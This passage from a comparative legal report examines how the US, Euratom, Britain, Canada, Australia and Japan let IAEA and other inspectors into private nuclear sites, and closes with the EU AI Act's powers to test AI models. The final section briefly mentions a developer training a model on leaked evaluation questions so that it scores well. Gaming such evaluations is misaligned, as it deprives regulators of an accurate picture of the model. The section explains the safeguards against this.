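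Other countries might see this as a weakness in the American promise, but it is less serious than a similar restriction would be in a state without nuclear weapons. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee observed that the IAEA had little to discover in a country with an acknowledged right to make weapons, and according to the Brill letter, inspectors were expected to come mainly to develop methods for use elsewhere. But the affidavit has to name a purpose that Article 4 allows, and for a parts factory the only one is to resolve a question about the declaration, so inspectors who wanted only to develop methods there would need the owner's consent.

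### Why ratification took until 2009

The United States and the IAEA signed the US Additional Protocol on 12 June 1998. President Bush sent it to the Senate in May 2002, and the Senate approved it without dissent on 31 March 2004. It took effect on 6 January 2009, according to the IAEA's *US Additional Protocol Enters into Force*.

Bush chose not to complete ratification of the Additional Protocol until Congress had passed a law to implement it. The NRC and the Energy Department could already demand information from the companies they supervised, but the Commerce Department had no power to make a rotor-tube factory report anything. American courts also could not apply the Protocol directly to an owner. Senator Richard Lugar introduced the first bill in December 2003 at the administration's request, but it expired when that Congress ended a year later.

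The president signed the Act in 2006, but it needed regulations before it could work. In February 2008 he issued an executive order telling agencies to write them, and the Commerce rules took effect on 31 October that year. The Senate had also attached two conditions, which required the president to certify that agencies would have rules for the national security exclusion, trained staff and completed security assessments within 180 days. These conditions protected defence sites and had little to do with private factories.

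By waiting, the United States avoided being bound by the agreement before it had a law to carry it out, as had happened with the chemical weapons treaty. But the wait weakened American diplomacy. In February 2004, Bush proposed that only countries that had signed an Additional Protocol should be able to import equipment for civil nuclear programmes. By November, 61 countries had brought one into force, including China, France and Britain. The United States, which had pressed hardest for the agreement, had only signed it.

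Industry did not cause the delay. The Commerce Department received two comments on its planned requirements. The Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, said its members expected no significant burden. The United States Enrichment Corporation thought it was too early to judge the risk to its secrets.

### Visits since the Protocol took effect

In 2008, the government estimated that about 129 places would have to report under the Commerce and NRC rules, and that the IAEA would visit two a year. The government expected each visit to take a company about 576 hours of work and cost it about $16,035.

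The forecast of two visits a year would have meant ten in the first five years, but Hanks recorded only two, both in 2010 at private sites in Lynchburg and Boyertown. The Lynchburg plant made nuclear fuel, which requires an NRC licence, so the visit there is weak evidence of how the Commerce procedure would work for a company without one.

There are no known reports of the government seeking a warrant under the Act. Any account of how the affidavit and short-notice entry work, or of what the offence means, therefore relies on the Act's text, without a court decision to confirm it.

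The nearest evidence comes from chemical plants. According to Hirsch, the OPCW had carried out hundreds of inspections of private American companies by 2004, and an operator had refused consent in only one case. Those owners had the same right to refuse and faced the same prospect of a warrant, but their industry had supported its treaty and had years to prepare. A rotor-tube maker facing its first foreign inspector at a day's notice might be less willing to consent, although the single refusal suggests that few owners see much point in making the government get a warrant.

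## Euratom: inspectors with direct authority over companies

To visit an American plant, the IAEA asks the US government, which relies on a licence, the owner's consent or a warrant to get the inspectors in. The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) needs fewer steps because its inspectors have legal rights against the companies themselves. They work for the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union.

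Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the *Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (1957) in Rome on 25 March 1957, and it took effect in 1958. They wanted a common market in nuclear materials and a regular supply of fuel for every user. Countries that share fuel need to know where it goes, so the treaty also made the Commission responsible for supervising the fuel.

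### What companies owe the Commission

The safeguards rules are in Articles 77 to 85 of the European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016). Article 77 requires the Commission to satisfy itself that nobody diverts nuclear material from its "intended uses as declared by the users". Unlike the IAEA, the Commission checks that material is used as declared, and the safeguards rules do not forbid military use. Article 84 exempts material intended for defence while it is being specially processed for that purpose and afterwards while it is in a military establishment. This exemption matters mainly to France, now the only member with nuclear weapons.

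Under Article 78, "anyone" who sets up or operates an installation for producing, separating or using nuclear material, whether a person or a company, must declare the installation's basic technical characteristics to the Commission. A plant that reprocesses spent fuel also needs the Commission's approval for its chemical methods. Under Article 79, companies must keep operating records, produce them for the Commission and tell their own government what they have sent, whereas American companies report to their own government first.

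Under Article 81, the Commission must consult a government before it first sends a particular inspector to that country. That consultation covers all the inspector's later visits. Inspectors who show their credentials have access "at all times" to all places and data, and to all people who deal with the material or equipment under safeguards, as far as their checks require. The government may send officials with them, provided this causes no delay. These governments have far less control over who enters a plant than the NRC has in the United States.

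### When a company resists

If someone opposes an inspection, the Commission must ask the EU's Court of Justice to order it. The Court's President has three days to decide. If delay would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and then promptly submit it to the President for approval. The national authorities must then ensure that the inspectors get into the places named in the order.

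National police may therefore still have to open the gate, but their government does not decide whether the inspection should go ahead. Unlike the American statutes of 1998 and 2006, the treaty does not list facts that the Commission must prove. The emergency order would cause the most trouble in the United States, because it allows entry before a judge has considered the case.

Inspectors report infringements to the Commission, which can act against the state or the company. Under Article 82, it can direct the state to end the infringement by a deadline and take it to court if it fails. Mahony, in *Commission to take UK to court over Sellafield*, reports on a dispute with Britain over information about its Sellafield nuclear site. The energy commissioner, Loyola de Palacio, complained that the government-owned operator had supplied "no clear timetable, no detail". Under Article 83, the Commission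 can punish the company itself. The treaty lists four sanctions in order of severity:

- a warning;
- the loss of special benefits, such as financial or technical assistance;
- up to four months under the administration of a person or board chosen jointly by the Commission and the state with jurisdiction over the company;
- the removal of some or all of its nuclear material.

The sanctions do not include fines or prison terms. But the Commission can order a company to surrender its nuclear material and can enforce that order in the member states. A fuel factory without uranium has to stop work, just as it would without a licence. The company may appeal to the Court, and an appeal suspends the sanction unless the Court orders otherwise.

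### The forgotten pallet at Lingen

Advanced Nuclear Fuels GmbH was a private company with about 200 employees that made reactor fuel in Lingen, Germany. Its American parent company in Richland, Washington, sent it uranium, and Lingen returned the empty containers. In May 1990 the company made a mistake that it had not made with any of the more than 350 consignments it had received since 1979.

On 8 May, workers moved a pallet with two containers out of storage to remove a box of uranium pellets. Someone then left the pallet outside, near the empty containers, and forgot it. It still held about 147 kilograms of low-enriched uranium in three boxes. On 11 May, another employee loaded it onto a lorry while preparing a shipment of 72 empty containers for Richland. The employee in charge noticed the labels warning of radioactive material, but he assumed that the containers were empty because of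 where they stood and relabelled them as empty. An ordinary haulage company drove the containers to Luxembourg airport, and they flew to Seattle the next day.

They reached Richland by road on 15 May, where a routine radiation check revealed the uranium. Richland told Lingen the same day, and Lingen informed the Commission on 16 May. The seals showed that nobody had removed any material, and both sides later agreed that the mistake had never endangered staff or the environment.

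After a hearing in July, the European Commission found that the company had exported nuclear material without advance notice and had failed to record changes in the quantity and composition of its stock (*Commission Decision of 1 August 1990*, 90/413/Euratom). The Commission put the company under administration for four months, the longest period the treaty allows.

The general regulation then in force required advance notice only for shipments above one "effective kilogram". For enriched uranium, this is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment. By the formula in today's regulation, the three boxes together came to less than a fifth of an effective kilogram. Lingen still had to give notice because special provisions the Commission adopted for the plant in 1985 extended the duty to smaller exports. The Commission can therefore write binding rules for a single private plant, much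 as the NRC does when it amends a licence.

The Commission accepted that the export was an accident. The company's annual stock check had found a difference of only about 0.1% between its records and the material on site. But the Commission blamed a series of negligent acts that no second check had caught. It also considered the amount of uranium significant, because someone could easily have enriched it further. The company intended to keep shipping containers regularly, and the Commission thought a warning would be too mild.

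The administrators' task was to check and, if necessary, amend the company's internal rules on safeguards, and to supervise how staff applied them. To do this, they could enter every office, read every document and give the management or staff any instructions. They did not take over the business. Germany had to agree to the appointments, and did so by letter on 15 August. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 20 August 1990* (1990) then named Etienne Van der Stricht as administrator, with two deputies, from 21 August to 21 December.

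### The company's challenge in court

On 6 October 1990, the company asked the Court of Justice to annul both decisions, in Case C-308/90. The appeal automatically suspended the administration. In November, the Commission asked the Court to put the administration into effect immediately, arguing that the administrators were needed to help set up a computerised monitoring system.

The company replied that the system was less important than the Commission claimed and that the company had already tightened its procedures. Lower Saxony's environment ministry had ordered some of the changes after a visit in May. The company had decided on its own to mark emptied boxes and check every load of empty containers for radiation. But it did not object to the administration running its full term.

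The European Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990) granted the Commission's request on 7 December, only two weeks before the administration was due to end. The Court noted that the company had not known that uranium was missing until others told it. For the two months before the order, half of the term, the administrators had been able to continue only because the company let them. A company that wanted them out could have used the appeal to exclude them for that time.

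The European Court of Justice heard the main case in October 1992 and ruled in its *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) 21 January 1993* (1993). According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 52* (1993), the Court accepted none of the company's three arguments.

The company argued that an unintentional export could not be a serious violation of Article 79. The Court replied that any failure to meet the duties in the safeguards regulation violated that article. The regulation required that the Commission be able to determine the plant's stock of nuclear material at all times, and the missing entries made that impossible.

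The company also argued that the Commission had punished it after the infringement was over. The company had decided the day after the discovery to change its procedures, and the changes were in operation by 1 August, the date of the Commission's decision. The Court answered that Article 83 does not distinguish between past and continuing infringements. It read the article as giving the Commission wide powers to keep safeguards effective.

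Finally, the company called the sanction disproportionate. It said that the Commission could have sent inspectors instead and that, because the company had cooperated, the administrators had only made some recommendations. The Court considered inspectors clearly insufficient because they could only verify the accounts, while administrators could impose instructions against the management's will. It also found that the company's cooperation did not make the sanction unnecessary, because nobody had established that the company's own improvements would have fully satisfied the Commission.

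This last answer is harsh on the company, which had reported its mistake within a day of learning about it. Other companies might hesitate to report an accident if they expected to be put under administration for four months as a result. But the uranium had gone to the company's own parent, which had good reason to report it. A recipient who wanted to keep the uranium would have said nothing, and Lingen might not have noticed the loss for some time. The case did not test the procedure in Article 81, because the dispute was about records and the company had not kept inspectors out.

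### Later warnings

The Commission was more lenient in its next case, in which its own inspectors had found problems. *Commission Decision of 4 March 1992* (1992) concerned a plant at Dounreay in Scotland that recovered uranium from scrap and was run by the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, a public body. In March 1991, inspectors told the operator about transfers of material that it had not recorded. The operator modified the plant in August, but the unrecorded transfers continued and the inspectors complained again.

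In November, the operator's own stocktaking showed an unacceptably large gap between the uranium in its records and the uranium it could measure. The operator closed the plant, and a second stocktaking in February 1992 reduced the gap to a level that measurement error could explain.

The Commission issued only a warning, partly because the plant had stopped running and could not immediately repeat the failures. It required one report before the plant restarted and another within a month of the restart. Blame alone does not easily explain the difference from Lingen, because Dounreay's operator had kept making errors after inspectors pointed them out. The Dounreay site also included military installations, and putting it under administration would have required the British government's agreement, although the Commission did not give this as a reason.

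In its *Commission Decision of 15 February 2006*, the European Commission warned the operator of Sellafield about its accounting and reporting, but did not find that any nuclear material had gone missing. The operator had four months to make improvements and another six to prove that they worked, according to The Irish Times' *Sellafield told its accounting 'not good'*. The Commission repealed the decision in August 2009.

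In 2021, the European Commission warned Portugal's national nuclear research centre in *Commission Decision (Euratom) 2021/1802* because the centre had not declared its technical characteristics correctly and on time and lacked a reliable accounting system. The centre had three months to report on its remedies. Of the four operators, only Lingen was a private company.

### What operators must report today

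The regulation that Lingen broke dated from 1976 and was replaced by Regulation 302/2005. An evaluation completed in 2022 found that the 2005 regulation had worked but was becoming less effective as technology changed. A new regulation replaced it on 6 July 2025 (European Commission, 2025).

The European Commission's *Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* covers any person or company that sets up or operates an installation to produce, process, store, dispose of or otherwise use nuclear material. It excludes holders of finished products, such as alloys and ceramics for non-nuclear purposes, if the nuclear material in them cannot in practice be recovered.

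Operators describe their plant in a questionnaire, which has separate versions for reactors, enrichment plants, fuel factories, waste repositories and other installations. They also send the Commission an outline of their planned activities and a general description of the site.

Operators organise their accounts by "material balance areas", parts of a plant in which they can measure everything that enters or leaves. For each area, the operator reports changes in the stock, lists the material present and compares this list with the records. Any difference is "material unaccounted for", the figure that led Dounreay's operator to close its plant. Operators must also notify the Commission in advance of certain exports and imports.

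The changeover will take several years. According to VATESI, Lithuania's nuclear regulator, operators have used the new forms for design information and planned activities since 16 December 2025, but most of the old accounting forms remain in use until 16 October 2028. According to a text published by the Council of the EU, the 2005 guidelines for operators also apply until the Commission updates them, although the regulation prevails if the two differ.

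The Commission still adopts special provisions for individual plants, like those it wrote for Lingen. It should consult the operator and the government closely and try to finish before the plant starts running. Consultation lets the company explain which parts of its process are sensitive, and under the preamble, the Commission should make every effort to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The regulation also encourages companies to consider safeguards when they design a plant, because cameras and measuring points are harder to install once the building is finished.

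### Two inspectorates at one plant

A private operator in the European Union can receive inspectors from both the Commission and the IAEA. They share the work under a 1973 safeguards agreement, in force since 21 February 1977. The parties are now the IAEA, Euratom and the 26 member states without nuclear weapons. France has a separate agreement with Euratom and the IAEA, in force since 1981.

Under the 1973 agreement, the Commission runs its own safeguards system and the IAEA verifies the Commission's findings, partly through its own measurements and observations. Companies send their accounts to the Commission, which reports to the IAEA. Both inspectorates may therefore examine the same uranium, but companies do not have to keep two sets of accounts.

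Article 81 gives a right of access to inspectors sent by the Commission, but not to IAEA inspectors. Article 77 requires the Commission to ensure that the Community keeps its safeguards promises to international organisations, so the Commission can use its own powers to support the agreement with the IAEA. An IAEA inspector still relies on what the Community and the member states have promised, and on national law if an owner refuses access.

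If the rotor-tube factory holds no nuclear material, the Commission has no authority to inspect it. The factory is then outside the scope of the 2025 regulation, and Article 81 allows access only as far as the Commission needs it to apply safeguards to nuclear material. The Additional Protocol, in force for the member states since 30 April 2004, does cover the factory. A European government that wants to be sure that IAEA inspectors can get in therefore needs a national law, as the United States did.

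### Why governments accepted these powers

Euratom's law binds companies directly, so a fuel factory can have duties under it without a national parliament passing a statute. The new safeguards regulation is "directly applicable in all member states" (IEU Monitoring, 2025). A separate regulation, also directly binding, gives the Commission powers over companies that make AI models.

The common court lets the Commission overcome a refusal without asking a national judge, who might favour a local company. It also lets the company challenge the Commission. Lingen lost its case, but the judges who heard it could have annulled the Commission's decision.

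Timing probably helped too, because the six founders agreed to these inspections in 1957, when Europe had hardly any civil nuclear plants whose owners might have objected. Lingen began operating 22 years later, so its owners, unlike those of the Arkansas reactor, knew when they invested that international inspectors could visit.

The member states also gave the Community a right of ownership over special fissile materials, such as plutonium and enriched uranium (Article 2 in the European Union's consolidated text). The Commission's power to remove a company's enriched uranium is easier to accept if the company never fully owned it.

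Governments did not always realise how much they had conceded. Britain joined Euratom in 1973, and on 14 November 1978 the Court ruled on the Community's role in protecting nuclear material. In Hansard's *Euratom Treaty*, part of the British parliamentary record, the energy secretary, Tony Benn, worried that the treaty might make all special fissile materials Euratom's property, with "very serious consequences indeed". In January 1979 he told parliament that, because of the ruling, Britain and the other members could not accept a planned IAEA convention on protecting nuclear material without the Community (Hansard, 1979). Britain has since left Euratom and had to write a national law to replace the treaty's safeguards rules.

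## Britain, Canada, Australia and Japan

A 1978 British law gives IAEA inspectors a personal right to enter nuclear plants, and a second law extended that right to factories without nuclear material. Britain therefore did not need a new law to admit them when it left Euratom, though it had to write new rules for its own nuclear inspectors. Canada relies mainly on licences and its own inspectors, and Japan lets IAEA inspectors enter with a Japanese official present.

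### Britain's right of entry

Under Britain's *Nuclear Safeguards and Electricity (Finance) Act 1978*, an inspector designated by the IAEA under the country's safeguards agreement "may enter any facility or part thereof" and do whatever the inspection reasonably requires. The inspector needs neither the owner's consent nor a warrant, and the Act does not require a British official to be present.

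Parliament created this right in British law, but its limits come from a treaty, the safeguards agreement. An inspector can use the right only in the cases the agreement specifies and, where the agreement requires advance notice, only after the IAEA has given it. An owner who thinks an inspector has gone too far would have to argue from the agreement's text in a British court.

Parliament also had to amend two older laws that kept outsiders off the sites of the Atomic Energy Authority and other nuclear installations. Otherwise, an inspector using the new right of entry might have broken those laws.

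It is an offence to intentionally obstruct an inspector, or to refuse, without a reasonable excuse, to provide information, allow an inspection or carry out an operation in the plant at the inspector's request. This last duty goes beyond giving access, because an inspector may need the staff to move a container or run an instrument. An evaluator testing an AI model would similarly depend on the developer's staff.

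These offences are all punishable by a fine, and the Act sets no upper limit if the case is tried on indictment, the procedure for serious offences. Only knowingly or recklessly giving an inspector false information can lead to prison, for up to two years. Directors and managers are also guilty if they agreed to the company's offence or if their neglect led to it.

### British factories without nuclear material

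The *Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000* does the same for Britain's Additional Protocol, which the government signed in 1998 and replaced with a new text in 2018. It would cover the rotor-tube factory if the Protocol opens that factory to inspectors.

Before anyone can inspect such a factory, the government has to know that it exists. Ministers may issue regulations requiring particular kinds of business to identify themselves. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the British nuclear regulator, can also serve a notice on any person demanding information that it reasonably believes the Protocol requires. A secrecy contract is no excuse for ignoring the notice. It also doesn't prevent employees from volunteering information to the ONR that they reasonably believe the Protocol requires, which is useful where only the staff know what a company makes.

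Inspectors may then enter any place that the Protocol opens to them and do whatever it allows there, subject to any managed access that Britain has arranged. A British officer may accompany the inspector but, unlike American officials, does not have to. No judge or minister has to approve the entry first, and a police officer may help, using reasonable force, if either the inspector or the British officer asks.

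Britain still has some controls on what inspectors do inside. The Protocol lets them use certain "other objective measures" besides the methods it lists, but in Britain these include only measures that a minister has specified in an order. The IAEA therefore cannot rely on the Act to make an owner accept a new technique until a minister has specified it.

The offences resemble those in the 1978 Act: wilful obstruction, failing without a reasonable excuse to comply with a reasonable request, and interfering with anything inspectors leave on site. The maximum penalty is again a fine.

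An inspector's power exists only within the Protocol, so resisting a demand that goes beyond it should not be an offence. But an owner who doubts that a visit is lawful has to decide at the gate whether to resist, usually without having seen the correspondence between the IAEA and the government, and risks a conviction if wrong. In Camara v. Municipal Court, the US Supreme Court thought it unfair to put an occupant in that position. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so a British owner's defence has to come from the wording of the Act.

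If an inspector's identity is questioned in court, the government can prove it conclusively with a certificate from the ONR. This does not help a manager who does not recognise a visitor's badge. Calling the regulator seems a reasonable precaution, and American licensees have a specific duty to do so.

### What a British warrant is for

Warrants under the Act of 2000 serve a different purpose from the American ones. A justice of the peace (a junior judge) may issue one if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that a place contains evidence of an offence under the Act. The warrant lasts for a month and allows an officer approved by the ONR to enter, by force if necessary, to search and to seize documents. The officer may bring other people, presumably including an IAEA inspector.

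In Britain, owners have a duty to admit inspectors even without a warrant, and a warrant helps the authorities investigate someone who may have broken that duty. In the United States, an unwilling owner has no such duty until a warrant is issued.

The *Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000* originally also had a separate power of entry for cases where someone had ignored a notice demanding information. A justice of the peace had to be satisfied that the person had failed to provide the information. That section is no longer in the Act, but ignoring a notice is still an offence, so the general search warrant remains available.

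### Secrets under the British Act

A person who discloses information about a particular business that was obtained under the Act or the Protocol can go to prison for up to two years, while an owner who turns inspectors away faces only a fine. Punishing leaks more heavily than refusals is a sensible way to reassure companies that have to admit inspectors.

The owner may still consent to disclosure, and officials may still disclose information for the purposes of the Protocol, a criminal case, import and export controls, a public emergency or national security. The protection lasts only while the business continues. If the rotor-tube maker closed and sold its designs, the buyer could not rely on this offence to protect what inspectors had learned, unless it carried on the same business.

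The wording covers "a person", so on its face it applies to an IAEA inspector as well as a British official. Immunity would probably hinder prosecution of the inspector, a problem that also worried critics of the American chemical weapons law. That law lets an American company sue its own government for a foreign inspector's leak, but the British Act gives companies no equivalent right.

### After Euratom

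Euratom had applied safeguards at every British civil nuclear plant since 1973, according to *BREXATOM* (2019), a paper on Britain's departure from Euratom. Euratom was also a party to Britain's agreement with the IAEA, so leaving removed both the European inspectors and the basis of that agreement. The UK government said in an impact assessment of the planned regulations that it would need a new "voluntary offer" agreement, as the United States has.

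Britain signed its new safeguards agreement and Protocol on 7 June 2018. The Nuclear Safeguards Act 2018 and an earlier energy law gave ministers the power to write the detailed rules. They made *The Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019* in February 2019, before Britain needed them, and the regulations took effect on 31 December 2020.

*The Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019* give powers to the ONR, not the IAEA. Their part on inspections lets the ONR examine records, make its own measurements, watch staff take samples and put seals on containers. The ONR must give the IAEA whatever information Britain has promised to report. If the ONR asks in writing, an operator must install equipment that independently confirms its figures, and nobody may interfere with that equipment in a way that makes its readings misleading.

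Many of the British rules resemble Euratom's. The ONR must receive notice of any export above one effective kilogram at least seven days before the operator packs the material. The threshold is the same as in the regulation that applied to Lingen. Smaller shipments to one country also require notice if together they could exceed the threshold within twelve months. An operator needs the ONR's written consent to withdraw material from civil use, and the ONR publishes a yearly list of withdrawals. The consent rule matters because Britain has nuclear weapons, and an owner might lawfully move uranium to a military programme.

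British operators deal with two sets of inspectors under two kinds of law. The ONR took over the Commission's work, but not its power to put a company under administration. The IAEA's inspectors kept the rights of entry they had held under the Acts of 1978 and 2000.

### Canada's licences

Under Canada's *Nuclear Safety and Control Act* (1997), nobody may possess or process nuclear material, make certain equipment or run a nuclear plant without a licence, unless the regulations allow it. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission may grant a licence only if it believes the applicant will make adequate provision for Canada's international obligations.

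The *General Nuclear Safety and Control Regulations* (2000) require every licensee to "take all necessary measures to facilitate Canada's compliance with any applicable safeguards agreement". Canada thus passes on to the company almost the same promise it made to the IAEA. The clause covers all the duties that the American licence rules list one by one, and would cover a new technique without an amendment. But a company cannot tell from the clause exactly what it has to do, and a court might hesitate to punish a company for breaking such a general duty unless the licence or an order had made it more specific.

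The power to enter belongs to inspectors appointed by the Canadian commission. At any reasonable time, they may enter a nuclear plant, or any place where they reasonably believe there is nuclear material, controlled equipment or a record that the law requires. They don't need consent or a warrant. To enter a home, they must give notice, keep to the rooms that hold the material or records, and come between 7 a.m. and 9 p.m. unless the licensee agrees to another time.

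Canada's provisions on inspection do not mention the IAEA. The Government of Canada's current text lets an inspector bring "any other person chosen by the inspector", so an IAEA inspector can come as a companion. The commission may also appoint anyone it considers qualified as an inspector, which seems wide enough to include an IAEA official. That official would then use Canadian powers, on conditions the commission set out in a certificate. In both cases, the law looks more like the American arrangement than the British one.

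### Refusing in Canada

A licensee can formally object. When the commission asks it for a test, an inventory or an inspection, it must report whether it will comply fully, partly or not at all. If it will not comply fully, it must give its reasons and propose another way or date to meet the same objective, which the two sides can negotiate over before anyone mentions an offence.

If negotiation fails, an inspector can order the licensee to take any measure the inspector considers necessary for compliance with Canada's international obligations. The licensee must obey at once, or by the deadline in the order, even if it has not yet had a chance to be heard. The commission must review the order and give the licensee that chance before confirming it. The commission can have its orders enforced as if a federal court had made them, and it can also suspend or revoke the licence.

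In Canada, a person who fails to give an inspector reasonable assistance faces a fine of up to C$5,000, six months in prison, or both. Breaking a licence condition, an order or a regulation can bring a fine of up to C$1 million, five years in prison, or both. Each day counts as a separate offence. A company that kept inspectors out would probably have committed both kinds of offence, and prosecutors could choose the heavier charge. Taking all due care to prevent the offence is a defence, but it is unlikely to help a company that refused deliberately.

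The inspection power does not mention force. An inspector who has grounds for a criminal search warrant may search without one if the matter is too urgent to wait.

### A duty to consent

The licence system left Canada with a milder form of the American problem, because some activities under the Additional Protocol involve people without a licence. Canada has dealt with this by amending the regulations to cover everyone who holds uranium, plutonium-239 or thorium, with exceptions such as natural ore. The amendment also covers everyone who carries out research on the nuclear fuel cycle or nuclear-related manufacturing that the safeguards agreement covers. They must report each year and keep supporting records. Under the amendment's last clause, they "must consent and submit to verification activities conducted by the Commission and the IAEA". The Government of Canada's text of late 2025 listed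 the amendment as not yet in force. It probably took effect on 25 March 2026, when the regulations last changed.

A duty to consent is odd, because consent means little if the law punishes people for withholding it. In Canada, withholding consent would break a regulation, which would be an offence carrying the heavier penalties. Requiring consent might still be useful in practice, since an owner who has formally agreed to a visit is less likely to challenge it later.

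The amendment also appears to widen Canadian inspectors' power of entry. If the rotor-tube factory were in Ontario and held no nuclear material, it would have to describe its work to the commission by 15 March each year and keep the supporting records. Canadian inspectors may enter any place where they believe there is a record that the regulations require, so they could enter the factory's offices without a warrant and bring an IAEA inspector along. It is less clear that this power would extend to every workshop on the site, but the owner's duty to submit to verification would cover any workshops it did not reach.

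Canadian law protects military and security information more precisely than it protects trade secrets. It defines "prescribed information" as information about nuclear weapons, a site's security and the routes of nuclear shipments, and makes unauthorised disclosure an offence. IAEA officials may receive such information to carry out Canada's agreements. The commission may pass commercial secrets to an international agency after obtaining whatever assurances it considers necessary, so the company depends on the commission's judgement, much as an American licensee depends on the NRC's.

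The table compares the British and Canadian rules as they would apply to an owner who refuses.

| | Britain, nuclear facilities (1978 Act) | Britain, Additional Protocol (2000 Act) | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the right of entry | IAEA inspector | IAEA inspector | Canadian inspector, who may bring others |
| Consent or warrant needed first | No | No | No, and the amended regulations make consent to IAEA checks a duty |
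| Force | The Act provides none | Police may use reasonable force | None stated for ordinary inspections |
| Maximum penalty for refusal | Unlimited fine | Unlimited fine | $1 million, five years in prison, or both |
| Protection for business secrets | No offence in the Act | Up to two years in prison for a leak | Commission may seek assurances from the IAEA |

### Australia and Japan

Australia has no nuclear power stations, and its main nuclear research site belongs to the government, so the private companies concerned are mostly uranium miners. The *Nuclear Non-Proliferation (Safeguards) Act 1987* sets up the country's nuclear safeguards system. It requires companies to have a permit to hold nuclear material and provides for IAEA inspectors.

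The Act includes the whole safeguards agreement as a schedule. Printing a treaty in a statute does not by itself bind anyone in Australia, so the binding obligations have to come from the permits and the powers in the body of the Act. According to the Federal Register of Legislation, the original Act required officials to use their powers in accordance with international agreements and made reports confidential. The first provision could help an owner resist an official who demanded more than the agreement allowed. Parliament has continued to revise the law, and the Register marks the October 2024 version as superseded in March 2026.

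Inspection of private companies matters more in Japan, because private utilities own most of its reactors and control the company that runs an enrichment plant at Rokkasho in the north. Its 1957 nuclear law, usually called the Reactor Regulation Act, lets a person designated by the IAEA enter the premises of companies that hold internationally controlled material. The inspector may examine records, question people and take samples, within the limits of the international agreement and in the presence of a Japanese official.

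Japan amended the Act in 1999, the year its Additional Protocol took effect, to cover companies whose work falls under the Protocol even if they hold no nuclear material. The rotor-tube factory would come under these provisions. Because a Japanese official is present, the government has a witness and the company has someone to appeal to on the spot. The British Acts do not guarantee this.

### Whose power it is

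Britain's two Acts give the power to inspect to the international inspector, while the United States gives it to an American official whom the inspector accompanies. Japan largely gives it to the international inspector too, but the IAEA's inspector cannot use the right to enter alone. In Canada the power belongs to Canadian inspectors, although the amended regulations name the IAEA as a body to which owners must submit. Britain's own 2019 regulations do not give the power to the international inspector either.

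The contrast also oversimplifies American law, because under the licence rules a nuclear company owes duties directly to the IAEA's inspector once the NRC has approved the visit. The countries differ most when the owner of an unlicensed factory refuses entry. An American official must then persuade a judge, a Canadian inspector can rely on a general power to enter, and in Britain the IAEA's inspector can ask the police for help.

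No prosecution for turning away an IAEA inspector is widely known in any of the four countries, so how an owner would behave under the British or Canadian rules is mostly guesswork. The lack of known prosecutions is weak evidence that the laws work, because an owner who refused and then gave way within hours would leave no court record.

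## The EU AI Act: a foreign regulator's right to test a company's model

The European Union's AI Act comes closer than any other law in force to making private AI developers admit outside evaluators. It lets the European Commission order a company to give it access to a model for testing, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to run the tests. A developer in California or China that sells its model in the EU must comply with this foreign regulator, which acts for 27 states, even though the developer's own government has never agreed to the test.

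Like the Euratom rules, the Act binds companies directly. The EU adopted it in June 2024, and the Commission's AI Office enforces the part that covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), every developer of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must also address dangers such as chemical attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control.

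### A representative inside the EU

Article 54 requires a developer from outside the EU to appoint a representative there before it puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, because a company with no office in Europe could easily ignore the EU's requests. The representative must check that the required documents exist, keep copies for ten years after the model's release and cooperate with the AI Office on request. The AI Office may deal with the representative instead of the developer.

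If the representative has reason to think that the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why. This duty is unusual for a company's own agent and could give the AI Office an early warning. But the developer chooses the representative and decides how much the representative sees beyond the documents. The EU also can't collect a fine from the representative, because the Act's fines for these models fall on developers. Developers that publish a model's weights under an open-source licence need no representative unless the model presents systemic risk.

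### From a question to a test

The European Commission tells companies that it treats technical compliance dialogues as a "first tool of choice" and may use its formal powers if dialogue is not enough.

The European Commission's first formal power under the Act is to request information. *Article 91*, in the Commission's online edition of the Act, lets it demand the documents that developers must keep and anything else it needs to judge whether they comply. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they send. A scientific panel of independent experts, which supports the AI Office, can also ask the Commission to make a request.

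Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a company's model to check compliance when the company's documents and answers are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks across the EU, particularly after the scientific panel has raised a formal alert. The AI Office must first consult the European AI Board, in which the member states sit, but it does not need approval from the board or a judge.

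To get an administrative warrant, an American official needs either evidence of a violation or a neutral plan for selecting whom to inspect. The second ground in Article 92 requires neither, but the AI Office must give the company its reasons in writing.

### What the evaluators can ask for

The Act mentions access through application programming interfaces (APIs), the channels through which customers' software sends questions to a model, and through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A developer could have argued for years about what those words cover. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) settles much of the argument. It took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, and it allows the Commission to ask for access to:

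- the model through an API, or from inside the company's systems;
- the source code and the model's weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the state of the system, which evaluators may inspect and change while they use the model.

The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. Its decision must specify the technical means, the conditions and the deadline, and may set a minimum speed and volume. Without a minimum, a developer could comply but answer test questions so slowly that the evaluation took months.

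The developer must also remove technical constraints that would materially impede the test. These probably include the filters that block customers' dangerous questions. Evaluators can't find out whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent if a filter blocks their questions about it.

The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a check on the developer's copyright policy would hardly justify a demand for the model's weights.

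The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. A developer that could read the test questions might train the model to answer them well, or work out what the Commission suspected. At nuclear and chemical plants, by contrast, company staff may accompany the inspectors and watch them. The drawback for the developer is that, without logs, it would find it harder to trace a leak to an evaluator.

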